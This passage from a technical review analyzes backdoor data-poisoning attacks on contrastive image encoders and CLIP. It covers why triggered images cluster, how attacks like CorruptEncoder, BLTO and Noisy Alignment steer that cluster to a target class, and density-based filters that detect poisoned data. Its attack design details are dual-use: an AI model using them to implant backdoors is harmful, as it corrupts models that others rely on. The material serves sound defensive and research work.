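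In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) tried to explain which of the equally good solutions training will find. They suspect that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, favors simple solutions. To study this, they used a linear encoder and a simplified contrastive loss, and examined the loss-minimizing solution with the smallest weights.

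Xue and colleagues proved two results that bear on triggers:

- **Too few dimensions.** When the feature space can't hold every feature, the smallest-weight solution keeps those with the highest variance across the dataset. In a related experiment on CIFAR-10 with two random bits added, widening the network from 4 to 128 raised accuracy on the finer classes from 34% to 77%.
- **Uneven augmentation.** If augmentation slightly disturbs the class feature but preserves irrelevant ones, the smallest-weight solution can drop the class feature entirely, however many dimensions are available.

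The proof of the augmentation result does not cover backdoor triggers, although the result seems to describe a trigger that survives cropping. The proof requires so many irrelevant features that almost every image has a different one, as in the random-number experiment, whereas hundreds of poisoned images share one trigger.

The result on dimensions may even count against a rare trigger, because a feature present in 1% of images has a variance of only about 1% of its squared strength. To match the variance of a class feature that takes the values +1 and −1 equally often, the trigger would need a strength of about 10. The theory supports the general idea that easy features can displace content, but it doesn't show that a trigger will do so at a 1% poisoning rate.

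Suppression also occurs in encoders trained on both images and text. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) links it to an earlier finding that CLIP gives unreasonably similar features to some images with different meanings.

Some evidence suggests that contrastive encoders don't learn the trigger before they learn content. In supervised learning, the loss on poisoned images typically drops much faster than the loss on clean ones. In a 2023 comparison, Li and colleagues found that the two losses fell at similar rates in contrastive learning, using SimCLR, BYOL and MoCo on three datasets. When they flagged the 1% of CIFAR-10 images with the most suspicious loss, they caught 92.8% of the poisoned images in supervised learning and 2.4% in contrastive learning.

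This counts against the encoder learning the trigger immediately. At a temperature of 0.5, a view that resembles every other view equally has a loss of 6.93. If the encoder grouped poisoned views by trigger alone, with clean views at similarity 0, their loss would fall to about 4.98, close to the 4.94 they would reach if they matched only their partners. So if the encoder had learned the trigger first, the loss on poisoned images should have fallen early.

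Li and colleagues' own explanation is that the encoder learns trigger and content together from the poisoned images. The content links these images to the target class, and the trigger links them to one another. In the encoders they studied, the trigger seems to have been easy enough to learn that the encoders eventually relied on it, but not so easy that they ignored content from the start.

Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, offer a more recent theory of how trigger learning removes content. They analyze an attacker who controls training and adds a loss term that aligns triggered images with images of the target class. Let v be the feature of a triggered image and u the feature of a target-class image, both of length 1. Then

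$$v = c\,u + v_\perp, \qquad c^2 + \|v_\perp\|^2 = 1$$

where c is the cosine similarity of v and u, and $v_\perp$ is the part of v that is orthogonal to u. This leftover part contains whatever the triggered image doesn't share with the target, including most of its original content. The paper treats raising c and shrinking $v_\perp$ as two separate objectives, but with unit-length features each implies the other.

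Triggered images form a compact group because they all approach the same target u. If each has a similarity of 0.9 to u, any two of them must have a similarity of at least 0.62. That similarity is 0.81 if the parts of their features orthogonal to u are unrelated. Chen, Gui and colleagues observed that the features of triggered images lost variation in directions orthogonal to the target during training.

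This route produces a compact group merged with the target class, whereas an orthogonal trigger produces a compact, isolated one.

### Poisoned images may repel one another only weakly

How strongly SimCLR's negative pairs oppose the grouping depends on the poisoning rate and the temperature.

The gradient that Robinson and colleagues derive gives each negative a weight proportional to exp(s/τ), where s is its similarity to the view in question. *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) uses the same weighting to compare negatives. For a poisoned view, the share of the total repulsion that comes from other poisoned views is therefore

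$$R = \frac{\sum_{\text{poisoned negatives}} e^{s_j/\tau}}{\sum_{\text{all negatives}} e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

Take the batch of 512 with five poisoned images again. A poisoned view has 1,022 negatives, of which eight are poisoned and 1,014 are clean. The similarities below come from the worked example of the mixing model, so the shares are an illustration, not measurements:

| Stage of learning | Similarity to poisoned negatives | Similarity to clean negatives | Share at τ = 0.5 | Share at τ = 0.1 |
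|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger not yet learned | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| a = 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 1.9% | 39% |
| a = 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.07 | 4.4% | 98% |

At a temperature of 0.5, the poisoned views supply less than 5% of the repulsion even when they have nearly merged. The loss gives the attraction between a view and its partner the same total weight as the repulsion from all the negatives combined, so the attraction outweighs the repulsion from the eight poisoned views by more than 20 to 1. These conditions are realistic, since Li and colleagues used a batch size of 512 and a temperature of 0.5 when they tested CTRL on SimCLR.

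At a temperature of 0.1, however, the poisoned views account for much or nearly all of the repulsion that each of them receives once the trigger has drawn them together. *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (2020) calls the loss "hardness-aware" because it concentrates on the negatives most similar to a given view, and finds that temperature controls how strongly it separates close neighbors. Weak repulsion could therefore be part of why triggered samples cluster at high temperatures, but it is a poor explanation at low ones.

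The calculation leaves out how much clean images vary in similarity. At a low temperature, the closest ones receive much of the weight, which would lower the poisoned share. It also leaves out the projection head. SimCLR computes its loss after this head, but researchers usually measure the grouping before it, so poisoned images could be close together in the encoder's features and still be further apart in the head's output, where the repulsion acts.

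Changing the batch size has little effect on the average share of poisoned images in a batch, because the numbers of clean and poisoned images grow in proportion. Raising the poisoning rate does increase that share, and with it the repulsion between poisoned images. Even so, when Li and colleagues raised CTRL's poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 from 0.1% to 1%, its success rate against SimCLR rose by 61.2 percentage points, so the extra examples of the trigger evidently mattered much more than the extra repulsion.

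BYOL and SimSiam provide a stronger test because they use no negatives. Triggered images still group under both methods, as the similarity gaps on CIFAR-10 showed. *DIFT*, a defense that Zhu, Jin and colleagues presented at AAAI in 2026, also found poisoned images in BYOL encoders by looking for unusually dense neighborhoods. The grouping therefore can't depend on how negatives interact.

Removing the negatives also doesn't reliably strengthen the effect. CTRL produced a larger similarity gap and a higher attack success rate on SimCLR, which uses negatives, than on BYOL or SimSiam, which don't. The randomly placed patch succeeded more often on BYOL and SimSiam. These methods differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of repulsion, but it gives no sign that repulsion is the main thing holding the group apart.

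BYOL and SimSiam must avoid collapse in some other way. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) splits each feature vector into a center, the average over all images, and a residual, the remainder. In a collapsed encoder, the center makes up the whole vector.

*The Common Stability Mechanism behind most Self-Supervised Learning Approaches* (2024) argues that SimSiam stays stable by keeping the center small. It attributes this to the predictor, a small network that tries to map the output for one view to the output for the other. Without the predictor, SimSiam collapsed on ImageNet-100 and its center became much larger.

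Neither paper studies backdoors, but their account suggests why this safeguard might not stop a small group from forming. Suppose that the poisoned images made up 1% of the data and had collapsed completely to the same unit-length feature vector, while the other images' vectors averaged to zero. The center would have a length of only 0.01, so a mechanism that responds to the center would respond very weakly to the collapse.

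SimCLR at a high temperature and SimSiam may therefore allow triggered images to cluster for similar reasons. Both prevent the whole dataset from collapsing but do little to separate the 1% of images that contain the trigger. This lets the cluster form but doesn't explain what draws the images together. The best explanation is still that the trigger appears in both views.

### What the theorem in DIFT explains

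Zhu and colleagues argue that dense clustering is inherent to backdoored encoders, and offer a proof. They assume that no input has a length greater than D/2, so any two inputs are at most D apart. They also assume that the loss changes at a limited rate as the weights or the input change, and that its gradient changes at a limited rate as the weights change. Finally, they assume that the attack A brings inputs closer together by a factor C, which they call the backdoor strength:

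$$C\,\|A(z) - A(z')\| \le \|z - z'\|, \qquad C \ge 1$$

After K training steps with batch size B and poisoning rate γ, their bound on the expected distance between the features of two inputs is, up to constants that they omit,

$$\frac{2L_\Theta(K-1)}{B}\left[(K-2)\left(s_\Theta + \frac{D}{B}\left(1 - \gamma^2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\right)\right) + L_\Theta\right]$$

Here $L_\Theta$ limits how fast the loss can change with the weights, and $s_\Theta$ limits how fast its gradient can change. The bound falls as γ or C rises. Zhu and colleagues infer that if both are large enough, the features of any two inputs will be nearly identical and the trigger will be the only feature left to learn.

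The bound barely changes at realistic poisoning rates, so it doesn't support this reading. Poisoning enters only through the factor 1 − γ²(1 − 1/C), where γ² reflects the chance that two randomly chosen training images are both poisoned. At a poisoning rate of 1%, γ² is 0.0001. The factor then can't fall below 0.9999, however strong the backdoor, so poisoning lowers the bound by at most 0.01%. Even at a poisoning rate of 10%, the reduction can't exceed 1%. A high poisoning rate and a strong backdoor still wouldn't bring the bound to zero, because the terms $s_\Theta$ and $L_\Theta$ remain.

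Common triggers don't satisfy the contraction assumption in any useful way either. CTRL raises chosen frequencies by a fixed amount, which leaves the difference between two images unchanged, apart from any clipping of extreme pixel values. C is therefore 1, and the bound no longer depends on the poisoning rate. Pasting a patch at the same spot erases differences beneath it, but the assumption has to hold for every pair of images, including pairs that differ only outside the patch, and for those C is again 1.

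The bound applies to any two inputs, with or without the trigger, so it can't explain why triggered images become closer together than clean ones. It also only limits how far apart two images can drift, which gives no reason for them to converge. The proof adds up how far the features could move as the weights change at each step, and the resulting limit grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

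Zhu and colleagues address triggered images in a separate proposition, which assumes that the attack also contracts distances between features:

$$C'\,\|f(A(z)) - f(A(z'))\| \le \|f(z) - f(z')\|, \qquad C' > 1$$

In words, two images have more similar features with the trigger than without it, which is already the compactness the proposition is meant to explain. The paper's observation that poisoned images form dense groups comes from its experiments and doesn't depend on the proof. To explain those groups, a theorem would have to derive the increase in similarity from the loss, the augmentations and the trigger.

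## How do attackers move the group onto a target class?

A compact group helps an attacker only if it lies in the part of feature space that the later classifier assigns to the target class. A linear classifier gives a feature vector f the score $w_k \cdot f + b_k$ for each class k and picks the class with the highest score. Suppose every triggered image lies within a distance r of a center m. The classifier will label all of them "truck" if, for every other class k,

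$$(w_{\text{truck}} - w_k)\cdot m + b_{\text{truck}} - b_k > r\,\|w_{\text{truck}} - w_k\|$$

The left side is the lead that "truck" has over class k at the center of the group. The right side is the most that this lead can shrink elsewhere in the group. When r is small, the position of the center practically determines how every image in the group is classified.

A compact group therefore makes an attack succeed on nearly all triggered samples or nearly none. If the group lies in the truck region, the attack success rate (ASR) is near 100%. If it lies in the frog region, the rate is near zero, below the 10% expected from an attack with no effect. The trigger ties the samples to one another, but the attacker also needs something that ties them to trucks.

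### A trigger can be too strong

Li and colleagues tested how these two ties interact by varying the strength of the frequency trigger (the amount added to the chosen frequencies) from 0 to 1,000. At each strength, they recorded the ASR and the mutual information between clean and triggered features, which indicates how much of an image's original content remains when the trigger is present.

To estimate the mutual information, they took 2,000 images and computed each one's features with and without the trigger. Two images count as neighbors only if they are close in both versions. For each image, the method finds the fifth-nearest such neighbor, then counts how many images are about as close in the clean features alone ($n_X$) and in the triggered features alone ($n_{X'}$). The estimate is

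$$I = \psi(k) - \frac{1}{k} - \langle \psi(n_X) + \psi(n_{X'}) \rangle + \psi(N)$$

with k = 5 and N = 2,000. The brackets denote an average over images, and ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. If the trigger leaves the content alone, images with similar clean features also have similar triggered features, and both counts stay small. Counts of 5 would give an estimate of about 5.9. If the trigger wipes out the content, the search has to reach much further to find five images that are close in both versions. Counts of about 86 would bring the estimate to zero.

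In supervised encoders, the attack success rate quickly rose to about 100% and stayed there as the trigger got stronger, while the mutual information dropped to its minimum. The label already specifies what a supervised network should output, so the network can use only the trigger in a poisoned image.

With SimCLR, BYOL and MoCo, by contrast, the attack success rate rose and then fell steeply, while the mutual information declined gradually. The entanglement ratio, which counts poisoned images among the neighbors of clean target-class images, rose and fell much as the attack success rate did.

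This fits Li and colleagues' view that content links the poisoned images to the target class and the trigger links them to one another. In the mixing model, the attack needs an intermediate trigger weight, because a weak trigger gives the poisoned images little in common beyond their class, while a very strong one leaves too little content to keep the group near the target class.

They found the same pattern with square patches on CIFAR-10:

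| Patch width in pixels | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 10.7% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 57.0% | 34.6% | 45.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 65.6% | 64.3% |
| 15 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 18.1% |
| 20 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

The smallest and largest patches in the table seem to fail in different ways. A one-pixel patch leaves the ASR at chance, as expected if the encoder never learned the patch. A 20-pixel patch pushes the ASR close to zero, far below chance. If the large patch had scattered the images evenly over the ten classes, about 10% would still have landed in the target class. The lower rate suggests that the images moved together into the regions of other classes, although the ASR alone can't show which ones.

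A larger patch also hides more of the image. A 20 × 20 pixel patch covers 39% of a CIFAR-10 image, so this experiment can't separate the effect of a stronger trigger from the effect of missing content. The frequency trigger doesn't completely cover any part of the image, so its rise and fall is better evidence for the explanation.

It is unclear why SimCLR fails at a width of 10, where BYOL and MoCo do best. Negative pairs can't be the whole reason, because MoCo uses them too.

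### Poisoning only the target class

SSL-Backdoor and CTRL put the trigger only on target-class images and rely on the encoder to associate the trigger with that class. Neither attack directly controls where the triggered group ends up.

Zhang and colleagues argue that this links the trigger only weakly to the target class. Both views of a poisoned truck come from the same picture, so the encoder can match them without learning that the trigger goes with trucks in general.

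To measure this link directly, Sun and colleagues trained SimCLR on poisoned CIFAR-10 for 800 passes through the data. After each pass, they computed the cosine similarity between the center of the triggered images and the center of the trucks, then divided it by the average similarity among all classes. This ratio measures how close the group is to the trucks, whereas the similarity gap measures only how tightly the group clusters. Neither SSL-Backdoor nor CTRL reached a high ratio, and both had low success rates.

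Sun and colleagues attribute the other two attacks' limitations to repulsion between poisoned images. As evidence, they report that poisoned images were less spread out under their own attack, BLTO, than under the other two. But any attack that produces a tight group will get this result, so it doesn't show that repulsion limited the others.

The evidence that augmentation hinders attackers is stronger, at least for CTRL. Sun and colleagues found that adding Gaussian blur to the victim's augmentations cut CTRL's ASR from 35.6% to 1.0% on ImageNet-100 with SimSiam. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues, who developed Noisy Alignment, found that removing blur raised CTRL's ASR from 22.0% to 81.1% on SimCLR and from 11.2% to 40.1% on MoCo v2.

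Blur may also explain part of the disagreement about CTRL on MoCo. Li and colleagues found that the attack worked on the original MoCo, whose recipe has no blur, while Dai and colleagues found that it failed on MoCo v2, which added blur. A direct test would have to change only the blur.

### Trigger in one crop, target in the other

CorruptEncoder makes the link to the target class an explicit goal. If one random crop of a poisoned image catches only the target-class object and the other only the trigger, the loss asks the encoder to give the two the same features. Zhang and colleagues choose the layout to maximize the probability of this event,

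$$p = \frac{1}{S}\int_0^S p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,ds$$

where s is the width of the crops and S is the largest width possible. $p_1$ is the probability that the first crop lies inside the object and avoids the trigger, and $p_2$ is the probability that the second contains the whole trigger and avoids the object.

CorruptEncoder used 650 poisoned images (0.5% of the data) and three pictures of the target class, and reached an ASR of 96.2% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. In the same test, SSL-Backdoor reached 5.5% and CTRL 28.8%, even though both used 650 pictures of the target class.

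The ASR also stayed high once the trigger exceeded a certain size, with no collapse like the one Li and colleagues saw. This makes sense if the content and the trigger serve separate functions. CorruptEncoder places the object that supplies the content beside the trigger, so a larger trigger doesn't hide it.

The best evidence that the crops matter comes from localized cropping, a defense that Zhang and colleagues tried. It takes the second crop from close to the first, so that both tend to contain the object, or both the trigger, or neither. This cut the ASR from 89.9% to 0.9% on a second set of 100 classes, and lowered clean accuracy from 61.2% to 56.3%. Localized cropping removed the pairing of trigger and object, but the trigger could still appear in both views, which is the usual reason triggered images cluster. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure whether the triggered images still clustered,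 but the result suggests that a trigger shared by both views isn't enough to attach the group to a class.

CorruptEncoder has one more weakness, which shows again why position matters. The attack moves triggered images toward the few objects that the attacker happened to use. If the classifier mislabels those objects, it will mislabel the triggered images in the same way, and the attack fails even though trigger and object match perfectly. An extended version, CorruptEncoder+, therefore aims to maximize

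$$\mathrm{sim}(f_o, f_e) + \lambda\,\mathrm{sim}(f_o, f_{\mathrm{cls}})$$

where $f_o$, $f_e$ and $f_{\mathrm{cls}}$ are the features of the object, the trigger and the center of the target class, and λ sets the balance. The first term attaches the trigger to the object, and the second pulls the object toward the middle of its class. The attacker can't add these terms to the victim's loss, and instead approximates them through the choice of poisoned images. The second term raised the ASR from 89.9% to 97.8%.

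### Optimizing the trigger against a simulated victim

BLTO replaces the fixed pattern with a small network g that computes a faint change for each image. Sun and colleagues limit the change to 8 of the 255 brightness levels per pixel. They train g by solving two problems, one nested inside the other:

$$\max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{sim}\big(f_\theta(t_1(g(x))),\, f_\theta(t_2(x_r))\big)\right] \quad \text{where} \quad \theta = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}}(\theta;\, D_g)$$

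The inner problem, on the right, simulates the victim by training an encoder $f_\theta$ with an ordinary contrastive loss on $D_g$, a dataset that contains images altered by g. The outer problem adjusts g so that, after random augmentations $t_1$ and $t_2$, any altered image x has features close to those of a real target-class image $x_r$. Alternating between the two problems favors triggers that still work after the encoder has trained on them.

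BLTO's objective includes the target position, and in the t-SNE plots by Sun and colleagues, its triggered images overlap the truck cluster, unlike those of the two fixed-trigger attacks. Sun and colleagues optimized the trigger against SimSiam, but it also transferred to other methods. On ImageNet-100, its attack success rate was 98.6% on SimSiam, 96.5% on SimCLR and 99.8% on BYOL.

Some of this success may have little to do with poisoning. Chen and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, BLTO's triggered images reach an ASR of 80–90% even on encoders that never trained on poisoned data. After correcting for this, they credit the poisoning with only 9 to 18 percentage points of BLTO's 99% ASR. The correction is smaller on ImageNet-100. With MoCo v2, for example, they credit the poisoning with 34.0 of 45.1 points.

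If Chen and colleagues are right, BLTO on CIFAR-10 works mainly by adding truck-like features that any competent encoder will pick up. Sun and colleagues themselves observe that the trigger resembles the target, and that it contained tentacle-like patterns when the target was a nautilus. They also report an ASR of about 10% for encoders with no backdoor. If they used BLTO's trigger for that baseline, their result contradicts the 80–90% figure. The corrected figure is the relevant one for understanding what contrastive training does to triggered images.

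### Teaching the encoder to ignore the rest of the image

The attacks so far do little to stop the original content of a test image from interfering with the trigger. If an attacker pastes the trigger onto a photo of a panda, the encoder may still respond mostly to the panda. Chen and colleagues call the original content "noise" and designed Noisy Alignment to suppress it.

An attacker who controls training can remove this content by directly aligning triggered images with the target class. Noisy Alignment imitates this by changing only the data. Like CorruptEncoder, it creates images whose two crops may show different things, but it places the trigger on a full picture of another class instead of on a background. When one crop shows part of a triggered panda and the other shows part of a truck, the encoder can match them only by ignoring the panda.

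Chen and colleagues tested this idea more cleanly with CLIP. They trained it on 50,000 image-caption pairs and added 250 triggered images with captions that described the target class. The attack success rate was 87.1% when the triggered images showed the target class and 100% when they showed unrelated things. This is probably because the model can use the dog in a picture to match it to the caption "a photo of a dog", so it relies less on the trigger. If the picture shows something else, the trigger is the only useful cue for matching it to that caption.

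On ImageNet-100, Noisy Alignment reached 97.1% on SimSiam, 84.8% on MoCo v2, 71.4% on BYOL and 64.8% on SimCLR. A version that controls which images the victim pairs during training reached at least 96% on all four. The gap on MoCo v2, BYOL and SimCLR is presumably due to random crops failing to produce the intended pair.

Noisy Alignment can also create several groups in one encoder. With a separate trigger for each target class, the attack success rate on SimSiam was 97.4% for one pair of classes and 92.7% for one set of four classes.

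### How the attacks compare

Each team tends to find that its own attack works best, so a comparison by a team that designed none of them is useful. Dai and colleagues ran the attacks under the same settings in May 2026, poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10 with "truck" as the target. Random guessing would pick the target class about 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 1% on ImageNet-100.

| Attack | ASR on CIFAR-10 | ASR on ImageNet-100 |
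|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 13% (MoCo v2) to 39% (BYOL) | Near chance |
| CTRL | 97.9% (SimCLR), 93.2% (SimSiam), 66% (BYOL), 10% (MoCo v2) | Near chance |
| CorruptEncoder | About 10% on all four encoders | Not tested |
| BLTO | 90.8% (SimCLR) to 92.8% (BYOL) | About 10 points lower than on CIFAR-10 |
| Noisy Alignment | Over 88% on all four, near 100% on SimCLR and BYOL | Near 100% on three, about 85% on MoCo v2 |

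The two attacks that are effective on both datasets, BLTO and Noisy Alignment, are explicitly designed to place triggered images of any class near the target. This fits the idea that moving the group onto the target class is the hard part. But CTRL does very well on SimCLR without such an objective, and CorruptEncoder fails even though its objective links the trigger to target-class objects.

Dai and colleagues attribute CorruptEncoder's failure to the clean trucks in the training data, which they think interfere with the link between trigger and target. That can't fully explain the failure, because the target class was also present when Zhang and colleagues got their 96.2% using the same 100 classes for training and testing. Dai and colleagues tested the attack only on CIFAR-10, whose tiny images may leave too little room for an object and a trigger in separate crops.

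The results for SSL-Backdoor on ImageNet-100 are also hard to reconcile. Dai and colleagues attribute its failure to a patch that is too small for large images, and Chen and colleagues did get rates of 34% to 70% with a 50 × 50 patch. But on MoCo v2, Zhang and colleagues measured only 5.5% with a 40 × 40 patch, while Chen and colleagues measured 50.9%. The small difference in patch size seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. The teams may also have used different patterns and target classes, both of which can matter.

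SSL-Backdoor is the clearest case of backdoored samples clustering away from the target class. On SimCLR, its similarity gap was larger than BLTO's, but its ASR was much lower. When Dai and colleagues calculated the gap from a classifier's class probabilities instead, SSL-Backdoor's was smaller, at 0.060 compared with 0.171 for BLTO. SSL-Backdoor therefore drew the features together at least as much as BLTO did, but the classifier's predictions for those images agreed less.

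The same data are a reason not to take the success rates too literally. If 90.8% of BLTO's triggered images were labeled "truck", at least 82% of pairs would share a label, against about 11% for clean images spread evenly over nine classes. The gap in final labels should then be around 0.7, but Dai and colleagues report 0.150. They computed the label gaps after fine-tuning the classifiers on a labeled fifth of the training data, which may have weakened the backdoor. An ASR depends on the particular classifier as well as the encoder.

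### When the grouping is the output

A contrastive clustering model sorts unlabeled images into a fixed number of clusters, and those clusters are its output. No later classifier assigns classes to regions of feature space, so an attacker who distorts the clusters changes the result directly. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (October 2026) describes such an attack, HBDCC.

The victim model trains with two losses. The instance-level loss resembles SimCLR's. The cluster-level loss uses a table of the probabilities that each image in the batch belongs to each cluster, with one row per image and one column per cluster. Training makes each cluster's column similar under both sets of views and different from other clusters' columns. Another term keeps the model from putting every image in one cluster.

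According to the paper, both losses contribute to the backdoor. The instance-level loss draws triggered images together, as in other contrastive encoders. Because their features are similar, these images receive similar cluster probabilities, and the cluster-level loss then reinforces the shared assignment. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't separate the two steps. Training with the instance-level loss alone and then clustering the features could separate them.

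In the main experiments, the researchers gave each class its own trigger and poisoned between 5% and 20% of the training images. At test time they added a trigger belonging to a different class. They measured clustering accuracy, the share of images in the cluster that corresponds to their true class:

| Poisoning rate | ImageNet-10, clean → triggered | ImageNet-Dogs, clean → triggered | STL-10, clean → triggered |
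|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88.9% → 86.8% | 40.5% → 16.7% | 78.7% → 9.3% |
| 10% | 88.4% → 73.3% | 25.1% → 10.1% | 76.5% → 10.4% |
| 15% | 88.8% → 61.8% | 37.2% → 9.6% | 75.1% → 9.6% |
| 20% | 90.2% → 58.4% | 35.1% → 7.2% | 74.5% → 8.4% |

ImageNet-10 and STL-10 have ten classes each, and ImageNet-Dogs has 15 dog breeds. Triggers lowered a clean model's accuracy by at most half a point, so nearly all of the damage came from training on poisoned data. The poisoned models mostly kept their accuracy on clean images, except on ImageNet-Dogs at 10% poisoning, where it fell from the clean model's 36.6% to 25.1%, a drop that a careful user might notice.

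These figures aren't comparable with the success rates of the other attacks. They show that triggered images leave their proper clusters, but not how many reach a cluster the attacker chose. The poisoning rates are also five to forty times the 0.5% to 1% typical of the encoder attacks. Under the threat model, the attacker has no labels, but the experiments used class labels to decide which images got which trigger.

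Poisoning a single class had a smaller effect. On ImageNet-10, at a 10% poisoning rate, accuracy fell from 89.3% on clean images to 80.5% on triggered images from other classes. The attack also worked on three other clustering models, where accuracy on triggered images ranged from 28.8% to 70.9%, compared with about 90% for clean versions of the models.

As in the experiments by Li and colleagues, a medium-sized trigger worked best. A 50 × 50 patch reduced accuracy on triggered images to 73.3%, compared with 82.9% for 40 × 40 and 79.4% for 60 × 60. The paper similarly explains that small patches may not survive augmentation, while large ones interfere with the image's content. Three sizes are too few to locate the optimum, but the pattern suggests that the balance between trigger and content matters here too.

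Training a poisoned model to imitate a clean one, using clean images amounting to about 10% of the dataset, partly repaired it. Accuracy on ImageNet-10 images with the trigger rose from 73.3% to 85.8%. The repair has limited practical value as tested, because a defender who already has a clean clustering model could use that model instead.

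## How do defenders find poisoned training data by looking for dense groups?

A defender who still has the training set can look for the poisoned images, delete them and train a new encoder. In a 2023 comparison, Li and colleagues found that three detectors from supervised learning did poorly on contrastive encoders. They had more success searching for dense groups of images, which don't have to be separate from the clean ones.

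### Why the older detectors fall short

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) flags the images with the lowest loss early in training. That suits it poorly to contrastive training, where the losses on poisoned and clean images fall at similar rates. Li and colleagues let ABL flag increasing shares of CIFAR-10, of which 1% was poisoned with CTRL's frequency trigger:

| Share of training set flagged | Poisoned images caught, contrastive | Poisoned images caught, supervised |
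|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.4% | 92.8% |
| 5% | 39.6% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 56.0% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 63.6% | 99.8% |

The contrastive loss does carry some information about which images are poisoned. Flagging 5% of the images at random would catch only about 5% of the poisoned ones, an eighth of what ABL caught, though Li and colleagues attribute the rising share caught mainly to the low poisoning rate. Of the 500 poisoned images, about 12 were among the 500 most suspicious images and another 186 were among the next 2,000, so poisoned images apparently tend to have a low loss, but seldom the very lowest. This is little help in practice, because discarding a fifth of the data would still remove fewer than two-thirds of the poisoned images.

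Activation clustering failed even when Li and colleagues gave it the class labels, because the target class split into two clusters less distinctly than some clean classes did. They attribute this to the mixing of poisoned and clean images. The silhouette score depends on how far apart two groups are as well as how compact they are, so a dense group inside the target class may not raise it much.

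SCAn, the other class-by-class detector, had less uniform results. It caught fewer poisoned images under contrastive training than under supervised training, but the size of the gap depended on the trigger. With false alarms limited to 0.5% of clean images, it caught 28.0% of the images with the frequency trigger in a SimCLR encoder and 63.0% in a supervised one. Allowing 2% false alarms raised the supervised figure to 68.0% but left the contrastive figure at 28.0%. With a patch as the trigger, SCAn caught 76.7% of the images under the contrastive attack and 85.5% under the supervised attack, both at the 2% limit.

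Real contrastive training sets have no labels. Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *ASSET*, adapted five older detectors to unlabeled data and ran them on a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned by CTRL:

| Detector | Poisoned images caught | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| SPECTRE | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| ABL | 20.2% | 1.3% |
| Activation clustering | 36.8% | 21.3% |
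| Beatrix | 73.4% | 2.8% |

Spectral signatures and SPECTRE flag images that are extreme along the main directions in which the features vary. Here they flagged poisoned images no more often than clean ones, which makes sense if the poisoned images form a dense group rather than scattered outliers. Beatrix, which examines correlations among the features and had 1,000 clean images for reference, did much better. Removing the images it flagged and retraining reduced the attack success rate from 81.4% to 16.8%.

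None of the five detectors caught even 10% of the poisoned images when Pan and colleagues used two patch triggers instead. Both attacks had an attack success rate (ASR) below 20%, so the encoder had barely learned either trigger. Detectors that rely on the encoder's response to a trigger therefore had little to detect.

### Filtering by density

Li and colleagues found that the features of triggered images were packed more tightly than those of any clean class in a SimCLR encoder, and used this to build a filter. The defender trains an encoder on the suspect data, computes the features of every training image, and runs a clustering algorithm to find dense regions. The defender then deletes the images in the densest clusters and retrains on the rest.

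Their main algorithm, DBSCAN, has two parameters, a radius ε and a minimum count N_min. It treats an image as a core point if at least N_min images lie within distance ε of it. Core points within ε of one another join the same cluster, and any other image within ε of a core point joins that point's cluster. DBSCAN labels the remaining images as noise.

DBSCAN finds dense groups without labels or a preset number of clusters. The poisoned group must be compact, but it doesn't need an empty gap around it. For example, a dense pocket inside the truck class still forms its own cluster if the surrounding trucks are too sparse to be core points.

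To choose ε, Li and colleagues computed each image's average distance to its N_min nearest neighbors, sorted these averages, and looked for the sharpest bend in the resulting curve. This gave ε = 0.3. They tried N_min at 30 and 100 on SimCLR with CTRL's trigger:

| Poisoning rate | N_min | Poisoned images caught | Clean images discarded | ASR after retraining | Clean accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
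| 1% | 30 | 96.6% | 10.2% | 13.3% | 80.1% |
| 1% | 100 | 80.1% | 0.4% | 43.8% | 81.8% |
| 5% | 30 | 98.8% | 9.8% | 19.9% | 77.8% |
| 5% | 100 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 59.8% | 78.1% |

With no filter, at a 1% poisoning rate, the ASR was 98.3% and clean accuracy was 82.1%.

At a 1% poisoning rate, CIFAR-10 contains 500 poisoned images and 49,500 clean ones. With N_min = 30, the filter removes 483 of the poisoned images and leaves 17. It also removes about 5,050 clean images, which make up over 90% of all the images removed. With N_min = 100, it removes only about 200 clean images but leaves about 100 poisoned ones. Those 100 are 0.2% of the remaining data but still produce an attack success rate of 43.8%.

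Even a moderate false-positive rate removes many clean images, because they far outnumber the poisoned ones. However, removing a tenth of the clean images, along with nearly all the poisoned ones, lowered accuracy by only two percentage points.

The number of poisoned images that remain after filtering doesn't fully explain the attack success rate (ASR). With N_min = 100, about 55 poisoned images remain at a 5% poisoning rate and the ASR is 59.8%, while about 100 remain at a 1% rate and the ASR is 43.8%. Differences between training runs could account for this, or the images the filter misses may differ in how effectively they implant the backdoor.

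N_min is hard to choose because the best value depends on the size of the poisoned group, which the defender doesn't know. If N_min is 30 and an attacker poisons only 25 images, the filter can find those images only if enough clean images also lie within the radius.

OPTICS, a related algorithm, is less sensitive to these settings. It visits the images in an order that follows the dense regions and records each new image's distance from those already visited. A run of short distances indicates a dense cluster. At a 1% poisoning rate, OPTICS caught 99.6% of the poisoned images and discarded no clean ones, which would leave two poisoned images in the training set. Li and colleagues don't report the ASR after retraining on this set.

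OPTICS took 1.5 hours, while DBSCAN took about 10 seconds. That may be acceptable for CIFAR-10, but in the worst case OPTICS's running time grows with the square of the number of images. At that rate, the full ImageNet training set of 1.28 million images would take about 1,000 hours.

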